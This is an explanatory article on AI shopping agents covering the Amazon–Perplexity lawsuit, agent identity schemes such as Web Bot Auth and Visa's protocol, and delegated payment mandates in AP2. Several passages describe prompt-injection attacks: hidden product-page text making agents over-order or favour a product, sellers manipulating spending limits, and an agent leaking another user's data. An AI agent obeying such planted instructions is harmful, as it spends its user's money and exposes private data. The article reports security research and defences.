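The argument about "whoever" is easier to accept, since it fits how financial regulators treat trading algorithms, which may make a decision but cannot be the party answerable for it. But even if the Assistant is a tool, it could be the shopper's or Perplexity's, because the shopper asks for a lamp and Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the site to find it. The judges decided this by looking at the connection between the computers, so the result depends on how a provider builds its product. Operator, for example, ran its browser on OpenAI's own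 servers. With an agent like that, the provider's machine contacts the shop, and the same test could make the provider the one who enters.

Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, sees a similar problem. In comments under the article, he writes that the ruling invites courts to examine what a provider does for its users, and that the provider will become the legally relevant actor once its role passes some undefined line. He expects inconsistent outcomes and high legal costs.

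Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to restore the injunction, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, so the earlier ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling covers only Amazon's chances of winning under two hacking laws, on the evidence so far, and the case continues in the lower court. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong other than a breach of contract).

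In a footnote that Goldman quotes, the judges also stated that the outcome "does not impair" Amazon's ability to regulate access through terms of service for its users. Amazon's customers agree to its terms, so Amazon could close the account of anyone who sends an agent, or even sue them. (Whether an agent's own click can accept a site's terms is a separate question.) A contract claim against Perplexity is less straightforward, because it is the customer who breaks the agreement with Amazon. Amazon would have to show, for instance, that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself or had wrongly led customers to break them.

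Breaking such terms would be far riskier if it were a crime. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, the Supreme Court warned in *Van Buren* that reading the hacking law this way would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". A breach of contract usually leads to a closed account or a claim for damages.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says the complaint relies on contract law and reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that.

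Amazon can also block agents without going to court, since the ruling doesn't require it to serve them. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon told the news site GeekWire that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon evidently recognised it anyway. Recognising one well-known product is easier than telling customers' agents apart from attackers in general, which Amazon didn't try to do. It blocked Muse whether or not a customer had sent it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

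### Amazon's case for control

Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decisions about whether to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. The comparison has some merit, because a restaurant whose soup arrives cold gets the complaint even if it never agreed to deliver, and Amazon has to handle the return when an agent orders the wrong lamp.

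In its letter, Amazon also treats undisclosed agents as a risk to customers' private data, and it says that Muse appears to capture and store login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history.

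Amazon also has a commercial motive for blocking Comet's agent, which does not display the sponsored products and other advertising that earn Amazon money when people browse. According to FindLaw, Perplexity told the courts that this worried Amazon more than security did, which Amazon denied. Amazon also has a shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested "Buy For Me", a feature in its app that buys from other companies' websites. By Hendrickson's principle, those companies must be able to refuse it as well.

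Each side's preferred rule has drawbacks. If websites are not allowed to exclude software, they lose a defence they need against real attacks. If any website can exclude any software by adding a line to its terms, Goldman warns that people could get into legal trouble through everyday activities unless they check for permission at every site they visit. One compromise would be to require agents to identify themselves and let shops refuse them only for stated reasons, but the hacking laws contain no such rule.

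### Open terms or closed platforms

Some economists expect agents that imitate human shoppers to be temporary. In the market they describe, every shopper has an assistant agent, every business has a service agent, and the two communicate directly. They disagree more about which agents will be allowed to communicate with each other than about whether this is technically possible.

Under open terms, any agent could deal with any other, much as any browser can open any website. This would threaten platforms such as Amazon, which earn fees partly because they put thousands of sellers into one standard format. A shopper's agent that can question each seller in ordinary language needs that format less. Platforms would still vet sellers and settle disputes, but agents could switch between platforms with almost no effort, and the competition would push fees down. Open terms require rival companies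 to agree on standards, and agents would need ways to find one another and to tell honest sellers from frauds.

In the alternative, which resembles today's app stores, a few firms with very large user bases give away assistants that can reach only the businesses those firms admit. The firms could filter out frauds and even insure shoppers against an agent's mistakes. They could also charge sellers heavily for access, and a person might end up with separate assistants for work and home that cannot coordinate. Meta moved in this direction in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its platforms could reach. Amazon shut out Meta's assistant eighteen months later.

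Events in 2026 support both predictions. Google, OpenAI and several large retailers have backed standards that any shop can adopt, while the largest online shop in the United States has been blocking other companies' agents. But shops can adopt the Universal Commerce Protocol and still choose which agents to serve, and Google can choose which of those shops to show first. Even if every agent could reach every seller, shoppers' agents would need a directory to find sellers, and whoever ran the most popular directory could sell its top places, as search engines do now.

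## Identity: showing whose agent is asking

A shop that wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to tell them apart. Suppose an agent tries to buy a lamp for one of the shop's regular customers. The shop, and later the customer's bank, would want to know which software is making the request, which company runs it, which customer it is acting for, and whether it is the same agent that bought a lamp yesterday without trouble. Authorization, meaning what the customer has allowed the agent to buy, is a separate question.

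"The same agent" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026), a survey of standards, research and products, distinguishes the model, the agent set up with particular instructions and tools, the running program, and the permission its principal has given it. Thousands of shopping agents may share a model, and any of them may run as thousands of programs at once. If the provider rewrites an agent's instructions, the model stays the same but the agent may choose different products. For an ordinary sale, the shop mostly cares about the provider and the customer, since only they can pay or answer a complaint.

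### Why the usual proofs fail

A password proves only that the sender has it. A copied agent has the same password, so the shop can't tell it from the original. Phone codes and scanned passports point to the customer but don't identify the software, and an agent that exists for two seconds can't wait for a code.

Many companies give their agents an API key, a long password that one program uses to get into another. If five agents share a key, the company can't tell from the log which one placed an order, and it can't shut out a faulty agent without shutting out the other four. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. In it, 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as having identities of their own. They also cite Entro Security, another vendor, which found 144 non-human identities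 for every human one in an analysis of 27 million. That count includes accounts for all kinds of software, so it doesn't show how many are AI agents.

Otsuka and colleagues compare human and AI identity in four respects:

| | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the identity rests on | A living body | A model, instructions and credentials, all of which can change |
| Persistence | Continuous over time | The model lasts, but the agent's working context often resets |
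| What a checker can verify | Stable features, such as fingerprints | No stable behaviour, since the same input can produce different actions |
| Legal standing | Has rights of its own | None, so it depends on a principal |

They conclude that engineers will have to design agent identity from first principles, but their ratings of existing standards suggest that a smaller change may be enough. They rate SAML, a standard for logging in through a browser, as failing completely, and SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, as ready for use. Ordinary server programs have no fingerprints either, and anyone can copy them. Comparing agents with people explains why checks meant for people don't work on agents, but not why checks meant for software would fail.

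### How a signed request works

The technical way to identify an agent starts with a pair of linked numbers called keys. The provider keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software that holds the private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. The scheme is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Unlike a password, the private key never goes to the shop, so thieves who break into the shop's computers can't use what they find to pose as the agent.

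A key doesn't identify its owner, so somebody has to link it to a name. A certificate authority does this by checking who the provider is and then signing a certificate stating that the key belongs to that provider. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing web requests, does this without a certificate authority. The provider lists its public keys at a web address it controls, and the agent sends that address with every request. The standard's current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), uses the address as the agent's identifier, so the provider can replace its keys and shops will still recognise it. Linking the key to a principal requires another credential, which names both the customer and the agent.

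To make a request, the agent's software signs a short text that contains the name of the shop's site, the time, an expiry time and a reference to the key. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, checks such requests for shops. Cloudflare fetches the public key unless it already has a copy. It confirms that the signature hasn't expired and that its one-time number hasn't been used before, then rebuilds the text the agent should have signed and tests the signature against it. The test fails if someone has changed the site's name or the expiry time along the way.

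The minimum signature in the draft covers the site but not the order. Anyone who copied a signed request could reuse the signature at the same shop until it expired, on any page and for any number of lamps. Encryption normally keeps outsiders from seeing the request, and an agent can also sign the page address and the contents. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare recommends about one minute, which seems much more sensible for a purchase.

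Revocation is the weakest step. If a thief steals the private key, the provider can remove the matching public key from its list. But shops keep copies of the list to avoid fetching it for every request, and they keep accepting the stolen key until their copies expire. The sample list in the draft allows copies to last a day, and the draft includes no way to warn shops sooner. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has a protocol for sending such warnings immediately. But each shop has to subscribe to them, while Web Bot Auth is meant to work between a shop and a provider that have never dealt with each other.

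### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a key listed at a certain address. Meunier and Major note that it establishes "nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. If the address belongs to a well-known company, the shop can reasonably infer who runs the agent. The shop can also recognise an agent that has visited before, but the signature gives it no information about the customer.

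The signature also stays valid if someone takes over the agent. Suppose a seller hides text in a product page telling AI agents to order ten lamps, and the agent obeys. The agent still holds the right key, so the order passes every check. Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering and list it as one of the ways a genuine identity can mislead.

Showing whose agent is asking is part of one of five gaps that researchers find in current technology. They argue that no credential can show what an agent intends, and that no system in use can prove which person authorized an action after three or four agents have passed the task along. An agent with valid credentials can still be hijacked, copied or impersonated. Companies also see little of what their agents do, and nobody has measured how much money or energy it would take to verify every contact between agents.

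Proof of identity doesn't establish intentions, whether the agent is a person or an AI. A con artist can fool an employee who wears a genuine badge, so companies use spending limits and second signatures. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers, recommends similar controls for AI agents: a spending cap, fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual, a receipt, and a way to undo the action.

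Otsuka and colleagues argue that companies see too little of what their agents do. They cite Gravitee's finding that organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. The near-twofold gap they describe means little, because the first figure measures confidence and the second measures the share of agents covered. The second figure is worrying by itself, since it means that on average more than half of an organisation's agents ran without monitoring or protection.

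Signing is also voluntary. Meunier and Major warn that a shop can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, since most people's browsers don't sign requests either. Signed requests therefore help a shop that wants to welcome known agents, but they do little for one that, like Amazon with Comet, wants to find agents that don't identify themselves.

The standard is also late, and companies have not waited for it. *web-bot-auth* gives 30 April 2026 as the target for sending finished specifications to the leadership of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the record of the draft's history, shows that the working group approved the first version on 1 September.

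### Visa's protocol and "know your agent" checks

A shop that has never heard of a provider gains little from knowing its web address. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which Visa vouches for the agent (Visa, 2025). According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets each agent and gives it a key. The agent signs its requests as in Web Bot Auth, but the public key is in Visa's directory. Mastercard's Agent Pay has its own directory.

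The agent also marks each request as browsing or paying, so a shop could let it look at lamps but not buy them. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) also limits each signature to one page of one shop and a single use. The agent can pass on details that identify its principal (the customer) or a card the shop already has on file, whereas Web Bot Auth does not cover the principal.

The two schemes aren't fully compatible. The IETF draft of September 2026 requires one fixed label on every signature and lets shops discard signatures with any other label. The version of Visa's protocol that Lohe and Allen describe puts its browsing and paying labels where the draft requires the fixed one.

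Visa calls its approach "know your agent", after the know-your-customer checks that banks must make. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, a Visa executive explains that the approach links a verified person or business to the agent and to the card the agent uses. Others use the phrase differently. Vouched sells identity checks on agents, modelled on those for bank customers. IT Finanzmagazin's *Sumsub KYA Update soll KI-Agenten kontrollierbarer machen* (2026) reports that Sumsub extended its own service in October 2026 to agents that use the Model Context Protocol. Loosemore uses the phrase for a set of checks that a company makes on every important request, rather than for a product.

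Vouched has also donated the framework behind its approach to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group for open identity standards. In April, the foundation announced in *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) that it had renamed the framework and would extend it to more agent protocols.

A check on a bank customer stays fairly reliable because the customer will be the same person next year. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an approved agent can behave differently as soon as its instructions or context change, and that approving one agent doesn't limit another agent that it hands the task to. A check on the provider would probably stay reliable for longer, because the provider is a company with a name and assets.

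Most of this was still at the trial stage in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected twice as many within months. Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) notes that agents still made few purchases. In November more than 85 European companies joined a Visa programme to test, among other things, how to recognise trustworthy agents, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026) lists pilots at Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and the business-payments firms BILL and Billtrust.

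### Public standards and agent IDs

NIST's identity guidelines do not cover software acting for a person. In February 2026, NIST began to address this gap by publishing a concept paper on identity for AI agents, and it took comments until 2 April. The paper covers authentication, authorization, proof of who did what, defences against hidden instructions, and governance. Otsuka and colleagues think its direction is right but say it offers no guidance that an engineer could follow. Also in February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a broader initiative on agent standards.

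In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation says an agent should present a credential that names both the user and the agent, instead of logging in as the user. A shop's records would then show that software placed the order, unlike the registrar's records in Sam's case. Otsuka and colleagues consider this a partial answer, because it works for one agent acting for one user but not for a chain of agents.

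Alan Chan and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They would give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID with information attached for anyone dealing with that instance. A shop could check whether the system holds a safety certificate, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an accident. They think the case for IDs is strongest where a system makes financial transactions or contacts people.

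Web Bot Auth identifies agents much less precisely, since all of a provider's agents can share one identifier. A shop can sell a lamp with only that information, but it can't work out why one session among a million ordered ten lamps unless the provider has kept its own records and is willing to share them.

### Agents that exist for milliseconds

Public certificate authorities are too slow for agents that exist for milliseconds, as Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino point out, but a company can also issue certificates itself. With SPIFFE, a small program on each machine checks details of any process that requests a credential, including the account it runs under and the software image it came from. If these details match the company's records, the process receives a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production.

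Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino also suggest a solution, in which an agent creates its own keys without asking anyone and proves that a trusted parent started it. Suppose a shopping agent has a lasting key that shops already know. It starts a sub-agent to compare delivery prices and signs a statement that a new key belongs to the sub-agent until 2:05 p.m. The sub-agent sends the statement along with its own signed request, and the shop checks both signatures. An ordinary computer can make tens of thousands of signatures a second, so the parent could easily vouch for five thousand sub-agents a second. The shop rarely has to worry about revoking the sub-agent's key, because it expires within minutes.

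A short-lived key signed by a long-lived parent solves the problem of speed, but shops would still need a common format for the parent's signed statement. Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation, and Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for longer chains of delegation. The parent's key also becomes more valuable to thieves, because anyone who steals it can create any number of sub-agents that look genuine.

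Shops would also have to count a sub-agent's conduct for or against its parent. Otherwise the parent could send out careless sub-agents and delete them before anyone complained. Shops would have more work too, because they would have to check two signatures for every newcomer and keep a record of each. Meunier and Major suggest that busy sites check a signature once and then issue a temporary pass, although a thief could steal the pass.

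Sub-agents often don't need separate identities. They can sign with the provider's key, and the provider can keep track of which one did what. The shop then deals with one lasting name, much as it deals with a company rather than with each of its clerks.

### What identification costs

A person can browse most online shops without saying who they are. Under Visa's protocol, an agent can show while browsing that it acts for a specific cardholder. With the customer's consent, it can also share an email address, phone number or loyalty number, which saves typing at the checkout. But a shop that recognised a regular, free-spending customer could raise its price before the agent had finished comparing products.

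Meunier and Major advise providers not to tie a key to one person and to avoid identifiers that last for years. That protects customers but makes it harder to show which principal stands behind an agent. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it, could ease this conflict. An agent could use one to prove that it acts for a customer whom a bank has checked, without showing which customer. Otsuka and colleagues object that every check still leaves a record of when it took place and who asked for it. Someone who collected enough of these records could map what a whole company's agents were doing. Privacy advocates therefore want the records kept apart, while investigators want them to be easy to connect so that they can trace this activity.

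Identification also gives power to whoever issues the credentials. Cloudflare planned to offer shops a setting that lets in every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard. If many shops switched it on and blocked all other agents, a programmer with a well-behaved home-made agent would need a card network's approval to use it at those shops. Card networks have little reason to vouch for agents that pay some other way.

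Otsuka and colleagues expect a two-tier system in which large companies can manage the paperwork and hobbyists can't, so shops sort agents by their owners' resources rather than their honesty. They add that people whose agents are refused may turn to channels that nobody monitors. Web Bot Auth avoids the gatekeeper because anyone can publish a key. But a shop has no reason to trust an address it has never seen, and whoever compiles the list of trusted addresses becomes the new gatekeeper.

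The freedom to publish keys also makes it easy for one operator to pose as many operators. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. The owner of a single domain can create any number of subdomains, each with its own list of keys, and each counts as a separate identifier. A shop could treat all the subdomains of one domain as a single customer, but the operator could then buy more domains. An operator can also run hundreds of copies of an agent on one credential, with each copy voting or leaving a review as if it were the only one. Special hardware can tie a credential to one machine, which makes copying more expensive, but an operator can buy more machines.

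For most sales this doesn't matter, because a shop is happy to sell a hundred lamps to a hundred agents if each of them pays. It matters when the shop offers a discount to new customers, limits concert tickets to two per person, or relies on reviews. In those cases the shop has to count principals instead of agents, so each agent must prove that it acts for a separate person or company. Visa can partly supply that proof because a bank has already checked the cardholder, although one person may hold several cards.

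## Delegated authority: what the agent is allowed to do

Even when a shop knows who runs an agent and which customer it acts for, it still has to find out what that customer has allowed the agent to buy. A shopper who clicks "buy" authorizes the purchase herself, but when an agent places the order in her absence, she must have given permission beforehand, in a form that the shop's and the bank's software can check.

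### Roles, tokens and scopes

Companies usually manage permissions through roles. An administrator defines a role such as "purchasing clerk", attaches permissions to it and assigns it to the people who do that job. This works reasonably well for staff, because their jobs change slowly and they know not to use a permission just because they have it. A clerk who is able to order forty chairs won't do so if the office doesn't need them. An agent, however, may do ten different jobs in an afternoon. If one role covers all ten, the agent has permissions for the other nine during each job, even though it doesn't need them.

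Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give another company's program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Suppose a woman wants an agent to read her calendar before it books a delivery. The agent's software sends her to the calendar company's site, where she logs in and sees what access the agent is requesting. If she agrees, the company issues the agent an access token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to each request. The token carries one or more scopes, short labels such as "read calendar", and the company refuses requests that the scopes don't cover.

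Scopes are usually too coarse for shopping. A scope could be "make payments" but not "spend up to $300 on toner this afternoon", because it is a fixed label that can't specify sums or dates. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, lets a program ask to pay a particular sum to a particular payee, but each service has to define and support those details.

Sub-agents tend to get more authority than they need. The easiest way for an agent to authorize a sub-agent is to pass on its own token, which lets the sub-agent do everything its parent can, even if it only needs to compare prices. OAuth lets an agent exchange its token for a narrower one, but the agent has to go back to the issuing server each time.

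Withdrawing permission can also be slow. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. If a user withdraws permission at 2:05, a token that expires at 3:00 may keep working for another 55 minutes, during which the agent can place many orders.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let anyone who holds a token add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key K, and each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

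c₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)  
c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "toner only")  
c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "at most $300")

The sub-agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and c₂. It can't remove the $300 limit because it would need c₁, which it can't work out from c₂. It can add a restriction of its own before passing the token on. The issuer recomputes the whole chain from K and rejects the token if the last code doesn't match or the request breaks any restriction, so each holder can narrow the permission but not widen it.

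Only someone who knows the secret key K can check a macaroon, and anyone who knows K can also create new ones. This works when one company both issues and checks the tokens, but a firm can't share K with every seller. Biscuits, a later design, use public-key signatures instead. A holder who adds a restriction signs it with a one-time key that the previous signer vouched for, so a seller needs only the issuer's public key to check the chain of signatures.

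Neither design keeps a running total, so somebody has to add up the spending as it happens. Otherwise, a purchasing agent authorized to spend $5,000 could give twenty sub-agents tokens for $300 each. Every token would be narrower than the original, but together they would allow $6,000 in spending.

A chain can also include parties that never present a token. Gong notes that an agent may depend on a model, a data supplier and a wallet operator, and asks whether "every economically material step remained inside the principal's mandate". A narrowing token helps when a sub-agent places an order, but not if a data supplier sent that sub-agent the wrong price.

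### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar ideas to shopping. Google published it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, further work will take place in the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

AP2 is built around mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy. The first version had Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, names that many descriptions still use. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two types: a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. Either can be open, meaning it sets conditions for a future order, or closed, meaning it approves one particular order.

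The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the hijacking of agents through hidden text, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. An agent may draft a mandate, but ordinary software without a language model has to check it. The user gives approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, such as one in a phone's wallet app. A "credential provider", which could be the same wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for approved purchases.

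There are two ways to produce the user's signature. The trusted surface can sign with a digital credential that an outside organisation issued to the user beforehand, or the agent's provider can show the user the mandate and then sign with its own key. The provider's signature is simpler to arrange, but the only witness that the user agreed is then the company that built the agent. AP2 requires providers to keep their signing key out of the agent's reach.

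| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Permitted sellers, acceptable products and quantities, the agent's public key | User, or provider on the user's behalf | Seller |
| Open Payment | Limits on amount, payee, payment method, dates and repeat purchases, plus the agent's public key | User, or provider on the user's behalf | Credential provider, seller's payment processor and, where relevant, card network |
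| Closed Checkout | The seller's signed checkout and a hash of it | User or provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Seller |
| Closed Payment | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the payment method | User or provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, seller's payment processor and, where relevant, card network |

#### With the user present

Suppose the user is watching while the agent shops. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a checkout that lists the items, prices and total. The agent then drafts a closed mandate of each type. The trusted surface shows both mandates to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint.

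The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase. The agent then gives the seller the token and the Checkout Mandate. The seller confirms that the cart hasn't changed, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. Both mandates contain a hash of the seller's signed checkout. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered a single digit of the checkout, so a thief can't attach the payment to a different cart. Finally, the seller and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

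This adds fairly little to an ordinary online purchase, because the user still sees and approves the final order. According to AP2, a traditional checkout can often replace it.

#### With the user away

In one of the documentation's examples, a user tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent states its interpretation of the request and drafts open mandates, which the user approves before leaving. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it without the matching private key.

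When the price drops, the seller signs a checkout as before, but now the agent signs the closed mandates and presents them with the open ones. The seller checks the order against the open Checkout Mandate, including whether the seller itself is on the list. The credential provider checks the payment against the open Payment Mandate. A condition that the checking software doesn't recognise counts as failed. If the seller is unsure whether an order meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to decide.

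An open Payment Mandate can also cover repeat purchases, such as one a month for a year within a total budget. Whoever checks the mandate has to keep count of these purchases, which a narrowing token alone can't do. If the mandate covers a single purchase, the agent must not try a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. AP2 allows payment companies to refuse overlapping orders but doesn't require it, so this protection depends heavily on the agent's own software.

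### Three orders for printer toner

Suppose a firm gives its purchasing agent $5,000 a month for supplies. When a printer runs low on toner, the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent and allows it to spend $300 on toner from two approved sellers within one hour. The firm has signed the purchasing agent's permission, and the purchasing agent signs the sub-agent's narrower one.

AP2 could express the monthly budget, but its current version doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. The firm would need something like a biscuit token that both sellers accept, or an employee to approve a separate mandate for the sub-agent. This example assumes that the firm has found a way.

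| Order | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| $280 of the right toner from an approved seller | Passes |
| The same toner at the same price from another seller | Fails, because the seller is not on the list |
| $280 of toner that doesn't fit the printer, from an approved seller | Passes |

When the sub-agent orders the right toner, the checks confirm that the firm authorized the purchasing agent, that the purchasing agent authorized the sub-agent, and that nobody has altered either permission. They also confirm that the order is within the limits on price, seller and time. If the firm had already spent $4,800 that month, the order should fail because of the monthly total, even though it is under the sub-agent's own limit.

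Under AP2's rules, an honest but unapproved seller would find its name missing from the Checkout Mandate and decline the order. A dishonest one might accept it, but the credential provider would compare the payee with the list in the Payment Mandate and withhold the payment token. For both checks to work, the firm must have put the list in both mandates.

The toner that doesn't fit passes because none of the limits specifies the printer. AP2's checks match products by identifier, usually a stock number, so somebody would have to turn "toner" into a list of products. If the list contained only cartridges that fit, the checks would catch the mistake. A fixed list suits a firm that reorders the same cartridge every month, but here the sub-agent's job may have been to find out which cartridge fits. If the purchasing agent listed cartridges for the wrong printer model, the toner would still pass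 with genuine signatures throughout.

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved an exact text and that nobody has changed it since. It can't prove that the text matches what the office manager wanted, that the toner fits the printer, or that the sub-agent had a good reason for choosing it. A clerk's signature on a paper order has the same limits, although a clerk who walks past the printer every day is more likely than an agent to notice that the toner is wrong.

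The limits still help, since the firm can lose at most $300 on this errand if the total is properly enforced. The AP2 documentation likewise argues that checking the limits keeps the worst outcome "strictly bounded" when an agent is hijacked.

### Attacks that leave the signatures intact

That argument assumes that the attacker can't influence the limits. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, showed how a seller might do so in version 0.2. In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. Misleading information from the seller led the agent to request a ceiling of $80, with no restriction on who received the money. The user saw the higher ceiling, accepted the explanation for it and approved the request. The seller then charged $80, which was within the signed limit.

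Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats and rate eight as high severity in at least one system configuration. Eight outside experts rated a sample of the threats and reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. However, the scores assume a system with no added defences. The researchers built their own test system because no complete public version of AP2 existed, and they didn't measure whether fraud checks at banks and card networks would have stopped the payments.

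Some remedies are simple. The approval screen can show the exact maximum price and point out a missing restriction, and ordinary software can reject any maximum above the figure the user gave. These remedies work for price limits, which software can check by comparing numbers, but not for a vague wish such as "a good camera".

In an earlier test of product choice, *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) asked a shopping agent for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent was built on the first version of AP2 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. When a product description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. Without the hidden text, this never happened. In a separate test, a malicious user tried to talk the agent into revealing other people's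 information, and it exposed another user's data in two of ten trials.

These are small numbers from one task and one model, and newer models may resist manipulation better. The user still had to approve the cart and might have noticed the wrong shoes. When the user is away, only the mandate's limits can prevent a purchase based on a manipulated ranking.

Weak software can also undermine mandates. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in version 0.2, most of them in Google's sample code. The researchers confirmed one on a running server and established the rest from the code. Developers can fix the sample code, but the paper attributes three of the vulnerabilities to the specification itself, including unenforced restrictions on payees. The specification does require the credential provider to check a list of permitted payees, but only if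 the mandate includes one.

### Recording priorities and trade-offs

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that a mandate should record not only limits but also the user's priorities, the trade-offs she accepts and the situations in which the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also founded the company Integria AI, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. All this happens even though every payment is authorized and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

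Some of these wishes are limits that nobody has encoded yet. The sample checkout in the AP2 documentation already includes a return policy, so software could test whether a purchase is refundable. AP2 also lets anyone define a new kind of condition by giving it a name, a format and a method of evaluation, so the travel dates and the number of bags could become conditions too. But a seller whose software doesn't support a new condition has to treat it as failed, so a user with unusual conditions would get many refusals until sellers added support for them.

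Trade-offs are harder to check. Suppose the user would pay $40 more a night to be near the beach. A mandate could easily include that figure, but the hotel's software has information only about the booking being made. To check whether the agent had respected the trade-off, the software would need the prices of the other hotels available at that moment. The agent could supply a list of the options it rejected, but the list wouldn't include any hotel it had overlooked.

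The user also has a good reason to hide her priorities from sellers, since a beach hotel that knew about the extra $40 could charge it. Wagman accepts that checks should not expose private instructions unnecessarily. AP2 already separates some of this information by putting price limits in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the seller gets the Checkout Mandate. But a seller that processes its own payments could see both mandates.

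Recorded priorities would therefore probably be more useful after a purchase than during it, as evidence of what the user asked for when someone must decide who pays for a mistake. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep mandates or how to retrieve them for a dispute. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework that may fill part of this gap. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework's proposed "Intent Services" would let the companies involved in a payment register and look up what the consumer authorized, including after the purchase.

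Even a very detailed record would leave things out. Hadfield and Koh compare an AI system's goals to a contract, and the comparison also applies to shopping instructions. Spelling out every unlikely event takes more effort than it is worth, and people also care about some things that no outsider could verify. The office manager wants toner that fits, but she also wants it to be genuine, not to leak and to arrive before Friday's big print job. She would probably think of some of these only after something had gone wrong.

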